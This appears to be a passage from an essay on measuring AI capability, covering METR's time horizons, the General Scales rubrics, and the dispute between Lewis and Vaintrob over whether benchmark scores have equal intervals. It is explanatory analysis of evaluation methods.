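METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR needed longer tasks because most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. A horizon well beyond the longest tasks in a test is mostly extrapolated from the fitted curve.

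The ratios between horizons also depend on whose time METR records. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired when both did tasks from METR's codebase. If the engineers were ten times as fast on every task, using their times would divide every horizon by ten and leave the ratios unchanged. But the ratios can change if the engineers' speed advantage varies between tasks. Suppose an engineer takes 6 minutes on one task and 1 hour on another, while a less experienced person takes 1 hour and 20 hours. If a system improves from a 50% chance of completing the first task to a 50% chance of completing the second, its horizon grows tenfold using the engineer's times and twentyfold using the other person's.

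### Hours of work and amounts of capability

Time horizons could be a perfect ratio scale of task length and still not be proportional to capability. In Lewis's example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, has a horizon of 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain represents more progress than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5.

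He admits that this may be a "cheap shot", because the estimates are very uncertain at such lengths and because the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress when measured by the 80% horizon. But any quantity that keeps doubling grows as much in each doubling as in its entire previous history. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, AI would gain that much capability every 3.6 months. Most people would not accept that conclusion, so they need some other relationship between minutes and capability.

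The time horizon can instead be put on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step. On that scale, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about 1.3 doublings. Lewis found that the logarithm of the time horizon is close to a straight-line function of the raw score on METR's tasks. Each doubling corresponds to about six percentage points, so the same improvement is about eight points. METR's complicated calculation therefore shows almost the same progress as a simple count of completed tasks, but expresses it in hours rather than as a percentage.

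The match is close because METR gives all the systems the same tasks, and in that situation the total contains nearly all the information about ability in a model of this kind. The hours come from the tasks, because human completion times range from seconds to many hours and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

Lewis explains this spread by arguing that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task becomes harder for them. He cites psychological studies in which completion times fit this pattern and differences in ability multiply or divide those times. A child might need minutes for a multiplication that an adult remembers instantly, and a non-mathematician might need weeks for a problem that takes a doctoral student an hour. On this view, a steady rise in ability produces an exponential rise in time horizons.

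That is a plausible explanation of people's times, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the logarithmic scale are equal steps in ability. A person who needs weeks instead of an hour may lack many separate pieces of knowledge. As Lewis acknowledges, someone could also argue that time is what matters and that intuition compresses large differences in ability. The data on human times fit either view.

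A more practical problem is that fitting a separate slope for each system can lower a system's score when it gets more answers right. When Lewis changed the records so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at all the short tasks it had actually failed, its 50% time horizon fell by about 25%, because perfect results on short tasks make the best-fitting curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The same change raised the 80% horizon. A score that can fall this way is a poor guide to capability, at least for small differences. Using one fixed slope for all systems would prevent this, because the estimate would then depend only on the number of tasks solved.

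The tasks also come from different collections, one of very short software actions and another of longer projects. Progress in the horizon sped up at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress in capability would produce such an acceleration. Lewis therefore warns against treating the accelerations in METR's graph and Epoch AI's index as independent evidence for each other, since a similar change in the tests could have caused both.

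Time horizons are also an uncertain guide to practical value. By Lewis's account, horizons rose from about one hour to about five over 2025 and 2026, while METR's estimate of AI's effect on software engineers changed from making them about 20% slower to, with many caveats, making them about 20% faster. Their productivity did not rise fivefold along with the horizon.

### The General Scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts with the content of each task. It uses 18 rubrics, each covering one kind of demand, with levels from 0 (none) to 5 or above. Eleven rubrics cover broad cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. Each level has a description and three example tasks.

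In one example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Working out that Sally will look in the basket may rate level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Ten simple additions in one question need no more quantitative reasoning than a single addition, although a test taker is more likely to make a mistake. The rubrics count this extra difficulty as amount of work. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

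A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 tasks, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's. They call the rated collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". To assess an AI system, they run it on these tasks and plot a curve of its success against the level of each of the 18 demands. They use the curves to determine the system's ability levels.

In both the index and ordinary item response models, a question's difficulty depends on which systems have answered it. The General Scales address this problem by rating tasks by their content, so a task keeps its demand levels even if every existing system learns to solve it. This also brings AI evaluation closer to the Lexile programme for reading, which rates questions by their content too.

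Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as quantitative, starting at zero with no upper limit. Zero means no demand, as a ratio scale requires. But a ratio scale also needs equal units, and here a person or a language model assigns levels by matching tasks to descriptions. This can show that a level 4 task demands more reasoning than a level 3 task. It is much harder to see how it could show that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2, or that level 4 is twice level 2.

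Suppose we relabel levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Every task keeps its description and its place in the order, but a system at the old level 4 would now be rated as having four times the ability of a system at level 2, instead of twice. Agreement between human and machine ratings wouldn't help us choose between the two sets of labels, because raters could agree perfectly using either. To justify one set, researchers would need to show how the differences in demand between levels compare, such as through a law linking the levels to something else they can measure.

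The paper's simplest kind of prediction doesn't need equal units. In the paper's example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the task demands 4. After the relabelling, those numbers become 2 and 8, so the prediction is the same.

The strongest part of the project is its evidence that demand levels predict success. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 kinds of task and trained a program to predict success on individual questions from their demand levels. It predicted success better than programs that used numerical representations of the text or a fine-tuned language model, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. In the models' profiles, larger models had higher knowledge levels, while models trained to reason at length had higher levels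 in logic, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds. Many benchmarks made demands that their designers hadn't intended, or lacked a good range of levels for the intended demands.

Zhou and colleagues point out that knowing DeepSeek-R1's average score on a mathematics competition, 79.8%, doesn't help anyone predict whether the model will solve a particular easy or difficult problem. Their results are good evidence that the demand levels capture something real about tasks, but don't show that the levels are evenly spaced.

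### The dispute over the vertical axis

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (February 2026), Lizka Vaintrob makes a shorter version of Lewis's argument. Vaintrob describes the typical benchmark as a "grab-bag" of tasks and says its designers stretch or compress parts of the scale when they choose the tasks. The scores can help rank models and record milestones, but they are a poor basis for saying that progress has slowed or that AI is halfway to some goal.

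One of Vaintrob's examples is FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. If a new model scores 20 percentage points more than its predecessor, it has solved 60 more problems. It may be much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that all 60 problems needed. To find out, someone has to look at which problems it solved, and the conclusion then depends little on the total.

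Combining many benchmarks might cancel out their separate distortions, but Vaintrob doubts it. Developers tend to build benchmarks that distinguish between the models of the day, so the distortions may be similar. If the average correlation were 0.3, twenty benchmarks with the same trend would amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence, by the design effect formula used earlier for groups of similar questions.

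Vaintrob is more comfortable with scales that have natural units, including METR's time horizons, the profits AI agents make, and how much faster people work with AI. Lewis thinks natural units solve only half of the problem. Any measurement involves a step from the number to the thing measured and another from that to what people care about, and good units help only with the first. For example, running speed has an excellent ratio scale, and a faster footballer is better if everything else is equal, but a footballer who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

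The two essays disagree less than this suggests, because whether the time horizon is a good measure depends on the claim it is used to support. It is in the right units for estimating how long a software task can be before a system is more likely to fail than succeed. Lewis's objection applies when people use the same graph as a picture of AI capability in general, as many do, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Researchers and businesspeople share it constantly, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

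The developers have generally been more careful. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the research paper, calls the method "just an early attempt". Lewis notes that METR has repeatedly warned that success on its well-defined software tasks doesn't translate simply into anything else. One reader replied to his essay that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. But Epoch AI also tells readers that changes in the slope of its index indicate faster or slower progress, a conclusion that depends on the index having equal intervals.

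A defender of these scales could answer that usefulness matters more than measurement theory. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon among models they had set aside to test the prediction. Scores on GPQA-Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks reduces noise and captures something that many tests share.

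It is weaker evidence that the intervals are right. The formula that converts the estimates into time horizons is

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

By this formula, a yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. The steady line and the exponential curve therefore show the same history on two scales, and the strong correlation can't show which scale is proportional to capability. A reader commenting on Lewis's essay on the forum LessWrong objected that taking the logarithm of the time horizon produces a straight line. Lewis replied that a convenient way to graph the data doesn't settle whether capability rises with the horizon or with its logarithm.

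A simple law connecting the index to many independent quantities would be better evidence. Scientists justified the temperature scale in roughly this way. The index and the time horizon are not very independent, since both come from logistic curves fitted to success on tests, many of which involve programming. Lewis sees some hope because researchers can reset an AI system, test it again without tiring it, and remove parts of it to see what changes, none of which they can do with people.

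Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because money has natural units and is closer to what many people care about. But revenue depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product, as well as on what the product can do. Even on a true ratio scale, extending a trend can be unsafe. One reader pointed out that extrapolating the growth in Anthropic's revenue would make it equal to the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

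Some comparisons avoid the problem. Vaintrob recommends measuring lags, such as how long one group of models takes to match another. If one developer's model reaches a score six months after a competitor's did, the lag is six months on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order, so nobody has to decide how much capability the score represents. Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The figure in months is much easier to understand and check than a gap of 0.2 units.

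Lewis also concedes that people can often rank large differences without a unit. Most would agree that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is, although nobody can say how many times further. Similarly, he accepts that capability is closer to being linear in Epoch AI's index than in the index raised to the 250th power. Rough judgements are therefore possible when gaps differ greatly in size, but the 20 points before GPT-5 and the 24 points after it are too similar to rank this way, since a modest change in the shape of the scale could reverse their order.
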